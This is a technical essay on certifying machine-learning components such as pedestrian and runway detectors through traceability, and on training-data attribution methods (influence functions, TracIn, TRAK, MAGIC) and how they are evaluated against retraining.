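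Engineers don't derive an architecture or a learning rate from the requirement. They try one, test the result and try another. Aravantinos and Diehl conclude that if people can't understand the finished artifacts, they should at least be able to follow the decisions that led to them. The procedure has four steps:

1. The engineers choose a metric that suits the function. It might tolerate a car that the network mistakes for a pedestrian, but not the reverse.
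2. They keep every version of the network, not just the last.
3. They link each version to its predecessor and to the metric values of both.
4. They check that the new value is better and write down why they made the change.

If they change the metric halfway through the project, they have to check the whole chain again.

One reviewer complained that the paper neither proposed nor evaluated a concrete metric. The choice of metric matters a lot because Aravantinos and Diehl want only one. Suppose that a tenth of the pedestrians in the validation set appear at night. Version 13 of the detector finds 92% of pedestrians by day and 72% at night, or 90% overall. Version 14 finds 94% by day and 64% at night, or 91% overall. The trace would record an improvement, although the detector has become worse at finding pedestrians at night, which is what the requirement is about. The engineers could avoid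 this by scoring each version on the part of the domain model where it performs worst, but then they would reject many changes that help everywhere else.

Developers can also cheat, as Aravantinos and Diehl admit. A developer could hand over only the final version and claim that it was, by luck, the first attempt. Assessors could require every project to start from a catalogue of simple approved networks, but the developer could still leave out everything between the simple network and the final one. Assessors could also limit how much may change at a time, for instance to one added layer, but that might rule out good designs, since some networks improve only after several layers are added. Honest developers also have reason to object, because a full history could reveal trade secrets.

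Hidden attempts would matter even if the final network were good. Suppose the engineers try 100 versions, each of which would find 90% of pedestrians in the long run, and test each one on 1,000 pedestrians. If the errors were independent, the best score would be about 92.4%. An assessor would have reason to discount that figure only if they knew about the other attempts.

Chen and colleagues' tamper-evident logs would make some of this cheating harder, because nobody could delete a logged run without being detected. Developers could still hide failed attempts by running them on a machine that keeps no logs.

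### Weights, outputs and training examples

Aravantinos and Diehl rejected traces from weights to training examples because nobody can interpret a single neuron. This objection doesn't apply to traces from outputs. Anyone can see that an object detector drew no box around a person on a dark road, and can look at the training images. A trace between them would connect two things a reviewer understands, even if the network itself stays opaque.

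It is also possible to compute such a link without interpreting any neuron. For their contribution scores, Chen and colleagues compare a training example $z$ with a test example $x$ at each of a set of checkpoints $C$:

$$\mathrm{score}(z,x)=\sum_{c\in C} g_c(z)\cdot g_c(x)$$

Here $g_c(z)$ and $g_c(x)$ are the gradients of the loss on $z$ and $x$, calculated with the weights saved at checkpoint $c$. Each gradient lists how the loss on one example would change if each weight moved slightly. The score is positive if the gradients point in similar directions, because a small training step on $z$ then also lowers the loss on $x$, and negative if they point in opposite directions, because the step then raises that loss. The calculation adds up the contributions of all the weights, so it doesn't require knowing what any individual weight does.

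Experiments can test how accurate such scores are, but even perfect scores would leave some problems. The 50 images with the most influence on the missed pedestrian might all show night, rain and parked vans, and the engineers couldn't tell from the list which of the three mattered. Scores also cover only images that are in the training set. If the detector missed the pedestrian because the set contained nobody in dark clothes, the engineers couldn't trace the error to any particular image.

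Bidirectional traceability is also unachievable. Engineers can trace every function in a project because the number is fixed, but a detector on the road produces new outputs many times a second. Tracing selected failures back to the data would help engineers investigate a missed detection, but it wouldn't show an assessor that every output has a justification.

### Readable neurons and formal rules

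Diehl had been more hopeful about neurons a year earlier. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, start from three things that certification is supposed to establish for ordinary software, and propose a counterpart for each:

- Reviewers should be able to understand the implementation. Traces from requirements to code serve this purpose in ordinary software. For a network, engineers would associate individual neurons with the features that activate them.
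- The implementation should be correct. Since coverage measures from ordinary testing don't work, engineers would use mathematical analysis to check the network against safety rules.
- The specification should be the right one. For a network, the specification includes the training data, so engineers would have to validate the data too.

Full coverage is too easy to achieve for some networks and infeasible for others. If each neuron either passes a signal on or blocks it, each neuron counts as a branch, and the number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the size of the network.

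If neurons did correspond to features, a trace could end inside the network, as Borg and his co-authors had suggested. An assessor could look for the neuron that responds to people at night, and might find one that responds to street lamps instead. But Cheng and colleagues concluded from their case study that the techniques of the time could make a network only partly understandable. Researchers have since used better tools to look for concepts inside networks.

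The case study also provides a small test of whether valid data are enough to make a network safe. The network suggests how fast a self-driving car on a highway should move sideways and how much it should accelerate, based on 84 inputs that include the car's speed, the nearest vehicles in each direction and the state of the road. The safety rule is that it must never suggest moving quickly to the left when there is a vehicle on the left. Cheng and colleagues made sure that the training data contained no such manoeuvre. They then trained networks of several sizes on these data and calculated the highest leftward speed that each could suggest with a vehicle on the left.

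The maximum speed ranged from 0.47 for the best network to 2.11 for the worst, apparently in metres per second. The researchers were surprised that not all the networks satisfied the rule. For the largest network, the software couldn't find the maximum in the available time, but in about three hours it did prove that the speed would never exceed 3 metres per second.

This supports the SAFECOMP reviewer's objection. The data were clean in the relevant respect, and an assessor could have traced them to the safety rule, yet some of the networks could still break it. Only an analysis of the finished networks revealed this. The networks had different architectures, which Aravantinos and Diehl could argue also belong in the trace. But a record of the architectures wouldn't have shown which networks to worry about, because the maximum didn't rise or fall steadily with size.

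It is a single case with very small networks. The rule is easy to write as a formula because "a vehicle on the left" is one of the network's inputs, whereas the pedestrian detector receives pixels, and nobody knows how to write a formula for "these pixels contain a person".

### Only the finished model and its test

If the training data don't determine whether a network is safe, the certification argument might not need them. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) come close to omitting them in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. They hold that certification needs only the final model, with its architecture, weights and hyperparameters, and a certification dataset, which is a test set that the developers never see. An assessor can rebuild the model from its record and measure its performance, much as people qualify a piece of hardware.

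Durand and Dubois describe tracing the training data as a healthy internal practice that "might not be as critical" for certification, since many different models could come from the same data. Both worked for Xwing, which was seeking FAA approval for an autonomous cargo aircraft, so they had an interest in keeping the list of required evidence short.

The argument is sound for failures that the certification dataset samples. If the pedestrian detector misses 8% of the people in the night images, that is its miss rate on those images, whatever the reason. The difficulty is with failures that the dataset doesn't sample, and the paper's own example shows how large that category can be.

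The example is a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. A hazard analysis allows it one failure in 10,000 approaches. The certification dataset has 3,488 images from nine flights. Even if each image counted as an independent approach and the network made no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 1 in 1,160, nearly nine times the allowed rate. Demonstrating the required rate through test flights alone would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

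Durand and colleagues therefore add simulation. An algorithm chooses landing conditions, tests the network on them, maps where it fails and uses the map to estimate the overall failure rate. In their demonstration, the algorithm varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. They stopped it early, when the estimate was 5.8 failures per 1,000 approaches, to show what an applicant could do next. One option was to use the network only within two nautical miles of the runway.

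The simulation can cover far more cases than nine flights can, but it varies only the conditions that somebody has listed. A failure that depends on a condition nobody thought of can be missing from both the simulation and the certification dataset.

In this example, the training data would help an assessor find one such blind spot. Durand and colleagues deliberately train on every runway where the aircraft will operate, at 65 airports, and call this "healthy" overfitting. The certification images come from the same operations. The splitting rule prevents images of a single landing from appearing in both sets, but allows different landings on the same runway. A network that had learned to recognise a runway by the hangar next to it could pass the certification test, then fail once the hangar was gone.

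An assessor who knew which runways were in the training set would see that the test can't distinguish a model that finds runways from one that has memorized them. Neither the final model nor the certification dataset contains that information.

The certification argument also depends on a claim about the training data, because the applicant has to show that developers didn't use any certification images. Durand and colleagues have a separate team hold back some images from each collection campaign before the engineers receive the rest. If the assessor trusts that team, this could work without a complete training record. But the engineers receive the test results and can try again, so the certification dataset gradually influences development. Aravantinos and Diehl would prevent this by using a test set only once. The Xwing procedure lets engineers learn the general characteristics of the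 failures but not see the images, which slows this influence but doesn't eliminate it.

Training records wouldn't reveal every blind spot either, because they include only the properties that somebody thought to note. Durand and colleagues rely on other software in the aircraft to catch what the tests miss. It checks whether the runway's corners make geometric sense, whether the estimated position has jumped and whether that position agrees with satellite navigation. These checks are close to the safety cage that Borg and his co-authors proposed. They protect people even when nobody knows why the network failed, but they don't help engineers work out which data to change.

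### Training data as the specification

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training examples as the specification of a learned component, whereas an ordinary component has a written specification. According to Finding 3-4, engineers need to specify how much training data a component requires and along which dimensions the data must vary.

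The recommended procedure starts with a catalogue of scenarios that covers the whole domain, much like a domain coverage model. For each scenario, the engineers collect some data, train the component and plot its accuracy against the amount of data. They then choose a target accuracy and use the plot to find how many examples they need. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 20% of people at night after training on 10,000 night images, and 10% after training on 100,000. If the trend continues, a million images would reduce the miss rate to 5%.

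This gives the engineers a reason to choose a particular number. Aravantinos and Diehl had no such reason and left "too few" undefined. It also connects a feature of the data to a result of the finished network, at least on average. But the curve doesn't show why the network improves. A detector that relied on street lamps could produce the same curve if the test images also had lamps.

The National Academies state that a specification of this kind "will always be incomplete". Nobody can collect every possible camera image, let alone every combination of images with other sensor readings. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that the network's response to an input between training examples will lie between their labels. This assumption can fail. For example, some of the highway networks of Cheng and colleagues suggested manoeuvres that resembled nothing in their training data.

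Training data are also an unusual specification because their mistakes can look like requirements. If an annotator forgets to draw a box around a pedestrian, the network is trained to miss that person. A network can also learn a shortcut that fits the data, as in the report's example of a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Finding 3-6 therefore calls for testing whether learned components have picked up spurious correlations, for example by changing the backgrounds of images. The pedestrian detector's engineers could remove the street lamps from their night images and check whether the detector still finds the people.

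The committee considers the tools for much of this inadequate. Its Research Gap 1 is the lack of good tools for specifying data requirements and collecting data that meet them. Engineers would need to analyze the operating conditions together with how the collected data vary, from the objects in a scene to the sensor signal.

In Research Gap 5, the National Academies call for scalable methods of explaining a model's predictions and attributing them to training examples. They write that existing methods, like debuggers, can help people find and repair spurious correlations but take a lot of labour. For each pedestrian a model missed, someone would still have to look through the influential training images and work out what they had in common.

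## Experiments that link single training examples to outputs

The National Academies asked for tools that attribute a prediction to training examples. Researchers have worked on such tools for about a decade. They can test one directly by removing an example from the training data, retraining the model, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Most of these tests have used small image classifiers or language models.

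### Leaving one example out

Call the missed pedestrian $z_{\text{test}}$ and one of the training images $z$. The loss $L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)$ is high when a detector with weights $\theta$ has little confidence that there is a person where one is standing. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights after training on all $n$ images, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the weights after training on all of them except $z$. The quantity to estimate is

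$$\Delta(z)=L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$$

This is a special case of $\tau_B(S)$, in which $S$ is the single image $z$ and $B$ is minus the loss on one pedestrian. The value is positive if training on $z$ lowered that loss and negative if it raised it.

To measure exactly how one training example affects an output, engineers need leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that example. Doing this for each of 100,000 training images takes 100,000 extra training runs, and more if chance differences between runs hide the effect of one image, as they easily can. The methods that follow are meant to avoid this much retraining.

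### The influence-function estimate

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 80s. Instead of deleting $z$, they ask which way the trained model would move if $z$ counted slightly more or less. The derivation has five steps:

1. Training minimises the average loss $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. At the minimum $\hat\theta$, the gradient of $R$ is zero.
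2. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$ has to satisfy $\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0$.
3. Since $\theta_\epsilon$ is close to $\hat\theta$, the first term is roughly $H(\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Solving for the change gives $\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
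4. Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$.
5. To turn the change in the weights into a change in the test loss, multiply by the gradient of the test loss.

The result is

$$\Delta(z)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ and $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ are the loss gradients for the training image and the missed pedestrian, with one number per weight. The symbol $\top$ turns the second gradient into a row so that the product is a single number. $H$ measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse $H^{-1}$ divides by that curvature. In directions where the other examples tightly constrain the weights, the curvature is high and removing $z$ changes little, but in other directions $z$ may be the only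 example constraining them.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neither is true of a typical neural network. The Hessian $H$ is also impractical to compute in full, because it has $10^{14}$ entries for a network with ten million weights. Koh and Liang instead compute $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ once for each test example, using an iterative method that only needs products of $H$ with a vector, and then take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each training example.

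For a logistic regression (a simple, convex classifier) trained on 55,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, the predicted changes closely matched the actual changes after retraining. For a small convolutional network, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. However, that network had only 2,616 weights, and the researchers retrained it from its existing weights rather than from scratch, which makes a large change less likely.

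### A line through three points

The method's main weakness appears even in a model with one weight. Fitting $y=wx$ by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), with loss $\frac{1}{2}(y-wx)^2$, gives a slope of $w=\sum xy/\sum x^2=23/14$, or 1.643. Without the third point, the line passes exactly through the other two and $w$ is 1.000.

For the influence estimate, the third point has an error of $6-3w=15/14$, so the gradient of its loss is $-3\times15/14=-45/14$. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is $14/3$. The estimated change in $w$ is therefore

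$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{3}{14}\times\left(-\frac{45}{14}\right)=-0.230$$

This gives a slope of 1.413. The direction is right, but the estimate captures only about a third of the real change. The other two points fare better:

| Point removed | Leverage | Real change in $w$ | Estimated change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | +0.049 | +0.046 |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | +0.257 | +0.184 |
| (3, 6) | 0.64 | −0.643 | −0.230 |

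Leverage measures how far an example's inputs lie from the rest, and so how strongly the example can pull the fitted model towards itself. In this model it is $x^2/\sum x^2$. For least squares, the estimate is always the real change multiplied by one minus the leverage. The formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, and a high-leverage point supplies much of that curvature. The formula therefore doesn't account for how much less the data constrain the model once the point is removed.

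This is a problem for safety because rare examples tend to have high leverage. If the training set has only one image of a wheelchair user on an unlit road, little else constrains the detector in that situation, so the estimate of that image's effect is likely to be too small. The ranking of examples can also become less reliable. In the table, the third point's real effect is two and a half times the second's, but its estimated effect is only slightly larger.

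Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report the same bias in models that have roughly as many parameters as training examples, or more, even for logistic regression. Their rescaled version of influence functions adds little computation and predicts the effects of removing training examples considerably better on a range of real datasets.

Koh and Liang report a more encouraging result. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have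 revealed this, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. Influence estimates can evidently rank rare examples highest even if they get the size of the effect wrong.

Leave-one-out can understate the influence of near-copies, even when it is calculated exactly. If the point (3, 6) appears twice, the slope is 1.783. Removing one copy lowers it to 1.643, and removing both lowers it to 1.000. Leave-one-out therefore assigns each copy a change of 0.14, although together they account for 0.78. Near-copies are common in driving datasets, which often consist of video in which consecutive frames are nearly identical.

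### TracIn, datamodels and TRAK

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the training run instead of imagining a removal. Their method, TracIn, asks how much the loss on the test example fell each time the network trained on $z$. If training uses one example at a time, these falls add up exactly to the total reduction in loss. In practice, they approximate each fall with gradients:

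$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights at step $t$, $z_t$ is the example used at that step and $\eta_t$ is the step size. Since nobody keeps the weights from every step, the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints. Removing the step sizes from this version gives the contribution score that Chen and colleagues log. With ten checkpoints and 100,000 images, the practical version takes a million gradients, or about as much computing as ten passes through the training data.

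TracIn handles near-copies better, because it credits each copy for the steps in which the network trained on it. But it describes what happened in one run, which can differ from what would have happened without $z$. The network might have learned the same thing a little later from other images.

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by changing a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ranked the images by influence on their own loss, which should be high for mislabelled images. More than 80% of the mislabelled images appeared in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions, with both methods limited to the network's last layer. This is evidence that TracIn is useful for cleaning data, but it is little evidence about whether the scores predict how removing a training image would affect the model's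 behaviour on another image.

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained many networks on random subsets of the training data and recorded each network's output on one test image. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts this output from which training images were in the subset. Each training image's coefficient is its estimated effect on the output. On CIFAR-10, the predictions for new subsets agreed almost perfectly with the average output of 100 networks trained on each subset.

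The coefficients measure something slightly different from $\Delta(z)$, because an image can have a larger effect on a network trained on half the data than on one trained on all of it. The main objection is the amount of computation required. An accurate fit can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs, so for a set of 100,000 images it may take no less computation than leave-one-out. However, the same runs can be used for every test image.

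In *TRAK* (2023), Park, Georgiev and colleagues get similar accuracy from a handful of networks. They replace the network with a simpler model for which statisticians already have a good formula:

1. Near the final weights, treat the network's output as a linear function of the weights. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
2. Shrink each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients.
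3. Apply the known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and average.
5. Set the smallest scores to zero, on the assumption that each output depends on only a few training examples.

Park and colleagues dropped the denominator that corrects for leverage in the third step's formula because it made little difference to their estimates. They judged this on benchmarks that average over ordinary test examples, so it is weak evidence that the correction doesn't matter for a lone image of a wheelchair user.

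### Scoring estimates against retraining

Looking at the top-ranked images and finding them plausible is a poor test, since two pictures can look alike without one having affected the network's response to the other. Park and colleagues therefore proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which has become the usual yardstick. They draw 100 random halves of the training set, train five networks on each, and average the output on a test example. For each half, they also add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two:

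$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(S_j)\big\}_{j},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j}\Big)$$

Here $f(S_j)$ is the average output after training on subset $S_j$, $\tau_i$ is the attribution score of example $i$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation. A correlation of 1 means the method ranks the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the true one. Researchers average this correlation over many test examples.

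TRAK matched datamodels on this measure while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. TracIn and influence functions scored much worse. The tests covered image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language model BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task.

Retraining noise limits the score that even a perfect method can get. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) estimates that for a ResNet-9 (a small image network) on CIFAR-10, the variance from random seeds is 3.43 times the variance from the choice of training subset. With five networks per subset, that would cap the score, a correlation, at about 0.77. For the small language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text), the ratio is 0.39 and the cap about 0.96. Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare without correcting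 for the noise, which the paper shows how to do with as few as two networks per subset.

An assessor has other reasons to be careful with the LDS:

- It measures order only. A method can rank the subsets well and still be wrong about the size of an effect by a factor of a thousand.
- It tests sums over thousands of examples. A method that was badly wrong about ten rare images could still score well.
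- It assumes that effects add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a counterexample with four groups of data, where the model needs at least one of the first two groups and at least one of the last two. No list of separate scores can express that.
- It is an average, and the assessor has one pedestrian.

For models too large to retrain hundreds of times, *LoRIF* (2026) uses a substitute that needs less compute, called the tail-patch score. Researchers take the top-ranked training examples, train the finished model on them for one more step, and measure how much more probable the output becomes. In the paper's tests, the score agreed closely with the LDS for all but one type of method. Using it on large models assumes that this agreement still holds, which nobody can check at that size.

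### Failures in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the method on a range of image datasets and network architectures. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks like the one Koh and Liang had used. They were often wrong for deep, wide networks such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. Accuracy also depended on a training setting called weight decay and on the choice of test images.

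A pedestrian detector would be much closer to ResNet-50 than to a shallow digit classifier, so this result counts heavily against using the plain formula as safety evidence. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) wrote that the cause of this result remained unexplained, and examined the validation metrics and procedures as well as the method.

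Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, suggested that researchers had been comparing the estimates with the wrong quantity. A large network usually has many equally good settings of its weights, and training stops before it reaches any of them. $H$ may then have no inverse, and the change in the minimum may not be uniquely defined. Researchers therefore replace $H$ with an invertible matrix, $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ is an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature and $\lambda$, the damping, is a small positive number that they choose.

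The modified formula answers a different question, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues set out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). It describes how the solution of the following problem changes as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero:

$$\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\big(\theta,\theta^s\big)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

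Here $\theta^s$ are the network's current weights, $D_i$ measures how far the network's output on training example $i$ has moved from its current value, and the last term penalises changes to the weights. The formula starts from the finished network and makes it fit $z$ less closely, while keeping everything else as close as possible to how it was. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the formula is exact for this quantity, which is called the proximal Bregman response function.

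This explains how an estimate can predict the result of retraining badly and still correctly answer a different question. It does more to justify the mathematics than to help the assessor. Saying that the pedestrian detector behaves as it does because of $z$ is a claim about where its behaviour came from, whereas the modified formula describes the effect of editing the finished detector. The formula's result also depends on $\lambda$, which has nothing to do with the data.

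Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) interpret influence functions more favourably in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They predict how the distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the dataset, and find that influence functions are a limiting case of this approach, even when the loss is not convex. Under this approach, a training example can matter because it makes the output less predictable, even if it doesn't change the average.

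### MAGIC and later results

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed most of the approximation. They fix everything random about training, including the starting weights and the data order, so the same data always produce the same network. The final output is then a very long but ordinary function of how much each training example counts. MAGIC works backwards through every training step, using the chain rule to compute that function's exact derivative for all the training examples at once.

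The only approximation left in MAGIC is the assumption that deleting an example has an effect proportional to that of slightly reducing its weight. This works best for small deletions, so MAGIC's predictions were almost perfect when the researchers dropped a random 1% of the training data, but less accurate at 20%. Its predictions were also about the right size, while those of TRAK and of EK-FAC, a version of influence functions that scales to large models, were off by orders of magnitude.

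*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate implementation. It compares MAGIC with EK-FAC and two other methods: SOURCE, which follows the training run in a few coarse segments, and TrackStar, which compresses the gradients to save space.

| Model and data | Method | LDS | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 1% removed | MAGIC | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
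| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 1% removed | Earlier methods | 0.25 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Gemma-2B (a language model), instruction data, 1% removed | MAGIC | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| GPT-2, WikiText | MAGIC | 0.98 | Quirke and colleagues |
| GPT-2, WikiText | SOURCE | 0.39 | Quirke and colleagues |
| GPT-2, WikiText | EK-FAC | 0.26 | Quirke and colleagues |
| GPT-2, WikiText | TrackStar | 0.18 | Quirke and colleagues |
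| GPT-2, WikiText-2, half removed | EK-FAC, average of ten models | 0.46 | Vary and colleagues |

The two scores for EK-FAC show how much the results depend on the set-up. Vary and colleagues averaged the attribution scores over ten models and the outputs over five retrainings, which reduces noise. The gap between MAGIC and the other methods is far too wide for the set-up to explain fully, but it does explain some of it. Fixing the randomness removes noise that lowers the other methods' scores, and those methods aim to predict an average over training runs, not the behaviour of one particular network.

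An accident investigation concerns one particular network, because the assessor wants to know why this detector missed this pedestrian. A claim in a safety case, such as "training on night images makes the detector find people at night", is about the training procedure instead. Engineers could assess such a claim by running MAGIC with several seeds and averaging the results.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the network, and engineers have to repeat the computation for every output they want to explain. On CIFAR-10, it took about 15 minutes on one high-end processor. For a pedestrian detector that takes a week to train, explaining each missed pedestrian would take most of a month. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single CIFAR-10 image, but took little longer for a thousand images than for one.

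The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning small changes in an example's weight have steady, predictable effects. Many standard procedures aren't, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. The same limit applies to a detector built on a network someone else trained. Quirke and colleagues note that if a model is published only in its final form, methods like MAGIC can cover only the fine-tuning users do themselves.

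Finally, the engineers need to repeat the original training run exactly, which depends partly on good lineage records. If they didn't keep the random seeds and the order of the images, or if their hardware adds numbers in a different order each time, MAGIC's results will apply to a similar detector instead of the one on the road.

### Text that matches an output

Some tools described as tracing outputs to training data search for matching text instead. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues presented in *OLMoTrace* (2025), searches trillions of words and word fragments of training text for passages that exactly match parts of a language model's answer. It then ranks the documents it finds using BM25, a standard search-engine formula that compares the words they contain.

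A match shows only that an output and a training document share text. The model might have given the same answer without that document, because the same phrase appeared in many others. The answer might also depend on a document that shares no phrase with it.

Exact matching is also easy to disrupt. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens (words or parts of words) but far worse than the paper's own tool on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks the match, and the short fragments that still match occur in many documents.

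Koh and Liang trained a network to tell dogs from fish, and one of the training images that most helped it recognise a certain fish was a picture of a dog. A search for similar-looking images would have missed that picture, and it could also miss images that influenced a pedestrian detector.

### The list for one missed pedestrian

All the scores in the table come from image classifiers and language models. Published tests of this kind on object detectors are hard to find, but there is slightly more work on control systems. *RL-IF* (2026) used 100 random subsets of training data to test attribution for simulated walking robots, and its method predicted the effects of removing data much better than TracIn did. *CUPID* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also use influence functions to estimate how a robot's performance would change without a given training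 sample. In medical imaging, Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), cites work on giving less weight to noisy labels, which is a different task from predicting how retraining would change a diagnosis.

The pedestrian detector's engineers would therefore be trying a largely unproven method, and they would first have to adapt it. Because a missing box has no gradient, they could use the gradient of the detector's confidence at that spot, taken before the threshold that decides whether to draw a box. They would also have to choose between removing whole images and removing single labels. If a training image shows six pedestrians, deleting it removes all six, but deleting one label and keeping the image would have the same effect as an annotator missing that pedestrian.

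Suppose they do all this and give the assessor the 50 training images that most reduced the detector's confidence in the missed pedestrian. The third image shows a dark road with a person whom the annotator overlooked. The assessor can see that the label is wrong without trusting the score, and probably would not have found the image among 100,000 others. Finding wrong labels is the best use of such a list, although Nautival's results suggest that measures that need less computation may find them just as well.

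The engineers don't yet know whether the bad label caused the miss, but they can now test this with 20 training runs instead of 100,000. They could train ten detectors with the corrected label and ten with the original, then compare the two groups' confidence scores for the missed pedestrian.

Assessors should expect correcting one label to have a small effect. If the detector's confidence was 0.31 and it draws a box only at 0.50 or above, the correction might raise its confidence to 0.32. In that case no single image explains the miss, and the assessor can only conclude that many images contributed. Unusually, four patients dominated the hospital model's result, because the researchers had left only four children in the data.

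An image that isn't on the list may still matter. If 200 frames of the same video taught the detector to ignore people beside parked vans, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so none might appear on the list. The approximate methods might also miss a rare image because its leverage made the estimate of its influence too small. Other images will be near the top only because the method overestimated their influence, and with an LDS of around 0.3 there could be many of these.

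An image that looks irrelevant may have influenced the output rather than being one of those errors. Koh and Liang altered single training images too slightly for people to see, and this changed the dog-and-fish network's answer on 57% of the test images it had previously got right. They targeted one test image at a time and retrained only the top layer, on 1,800 images, so a large detector would probably be harder to manipulate. Still, an assessor who ruled out every harmless-looking image could miss the one responsible for the output.

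The engineers would have to change whole groups of images to learn which shared feature of the harmful images matters. For the single missed pedestrian, the safety case should include the result of the 20 training runs as evidence. The list shows why the engineers chose those runs.

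## Experiments that link features of the data to outputs

The pedestrian detector's requirement mentions night, and no requirement will ever mention training image 48,213. To connect the requirement with the detector's behaviour, an assessor needs to know what a whole data feature does to the outputs. This involves three claims:

1. The feature is present in the data. The engineers can test this by counting the night images.
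2. The model has come to represent the feature, so its internal activity differs between night and day. Researchers test this by trying to read the feature off that activity.
3. The output depends on the feature. The test is to change the feature and see whether the output changes too.

The National Academies point out that networks learn to represent only what their training task requires, so a feature can be common in the data and still have little effect on the network. A network can also represent a feature without using it.

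Engineers can test the third claim in two ways. Changing the feature in a test image shows what the trained detector responds to. Tracing that response back to the data requires changing the feature in the training data and retraining the detector, which takes far more computation.

### Two models that learned the wrong feature

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, Indiana University.

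Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital. One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image.

The other case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner, much like a watermark. One classifier, which used an older technique called Fisher vectors, relied on this tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the classifier much less confident that they showed horses, and pasting it onto a picture of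 a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

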